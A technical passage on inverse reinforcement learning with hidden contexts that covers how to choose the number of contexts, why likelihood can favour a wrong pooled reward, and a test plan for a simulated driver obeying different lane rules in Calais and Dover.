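When the contexts are hidden, the natural way to choose their number is to fit models with increasing numbers of contexts and keep the smallest number beyond which the held-out likelihood stops improving. The split between training and held-out data should keep each trip whole, and preferably keep all of a driver's trips together, because the driver's choice at one junction reveals the context at the next. The score for a held-out trip should average its likelihood over the contexts, weighted by each context's overall share. If the tester instead picks the context that best fits the trip, extra contexts will nearly always seem to help.

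On ten-junction trips with equal shares, a model with one context scores about −6.9 per trip and a model with two scores −1.25, so it is easy to choose between them. The choice becomes hard when Dover supplies 1% of the trips, because a sample of 100 withheld trips has a 37% chance of including none from Dover, and on such a sample the two models differ by only 0.02 per trip.

Snoswell and colleagues varied the number of learned contexts from one to five when the true number was three. The grouping of trips was best at three, and the generalised EVD stopped improving there. But the negative log-likelihood generally rose with the number of contexts, so likelihood alone would have favoured too few. To choose the number, they suggest cross-validation, a penalty for extra parameters or a preliminary clustering that infers it. Bighashdel and colleagues infer the number during the fit, but held-out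 trips are still a useful way to check it.

A second criterion for the number of groups is stability. One can refit the model on random subsets of the trips and from different initial parameters, then choose a number for which the same trips are grouped together each time. Mone and colleagues choose their groups in a similar way. But stable groups can still have the same reward, as their split of the reacher's goals by elbow position shows.

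A model with higher likelihood can still have worse rewards, even with the right number of contexts. Suppose 90% of trips come from Calais and the rest from Dover. One model has learned the correct rule for each country but is underconfident, predicting the lawful lane only 60% of the time in both. The other is a pooled reward that predicts the right-hand lane 89% of the time everywhere. The pooled reward has the higher average log-likelihood per choice, at −0.34 against −0.51, because it predicts confidently in Calais, where most trips come from. But a car that maximises it always breaks the law in Dover, while a car that maximises the underconfident model's rewards obeys the law in both countries. Measuring EVD within each country shows the pooled reward's failure in Dover.

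### A test plan for the two-rule driver

The plan starts in a simulator, where the designer sets the true reward. The simulated drivers obey the local rule 99% of the time, and their trips cover ten junctions, three intentions, and dry and icy roads in both countries. In every training set, 80% of the trips come from Calais. The test set has an equal number of trips from each country, all by drivers absent from training, and some of these trips start in the wrong lane. The baseline is a pooled reward. The table shows the expected result of each test for a single lane choice.

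| Test | Correct reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| EVD, Calais / Dover | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4.6 |
| Reward distance, Calais / Dover | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Held-out log-likelihood, Calais / Dover | −0.06 / −0.06 | −0.24 / −1.57 |
| Dover scenes with a Calais label | Right lane, 99% | Right lane, 79%, as before |
| Left turns in Calais, withheld from training | Right lane, 99% | Right lane, 79% |
| Ice in Dover, withheld from training, with a retrained policy | Left lane | Right lane |
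| Gap for the lawful lane with 10% wrong labels, Calais / Dover | 3.3 / 0.8 | 1.35 / −1.35 |

A second baseline, with a separate reward for each combination of country and intention, should fail only on the withheld left turns. The plan should also include the lorry that blocks the lawful lane, at a junction where the car can wait, because no other test here checks the order of the second and third choices.

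The test needs at least 300 choices per country, because if a policy that should always obey the law does so in all 300, its true violation rate is unlikely to exceed 1%. For the unlabelled version, the tester hides the country labels, fits models with one to four contexts from many starting points, and checks that held-out fit and stability both support choosing two contexts. The generalised EVD should then be close to zero, and neither country's pairing should be much worse than the other's.

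Researchers can then repeat the tests of likelihood, swapped labels, withheld turns and corrupted labels on recorded human trips. The best recordings would follow the same people in both countries. With the label swapped, the model would predict how a particular driver behaves on the other side of the Channel, and researchers could check the prediction against that driver's recorded trips there.
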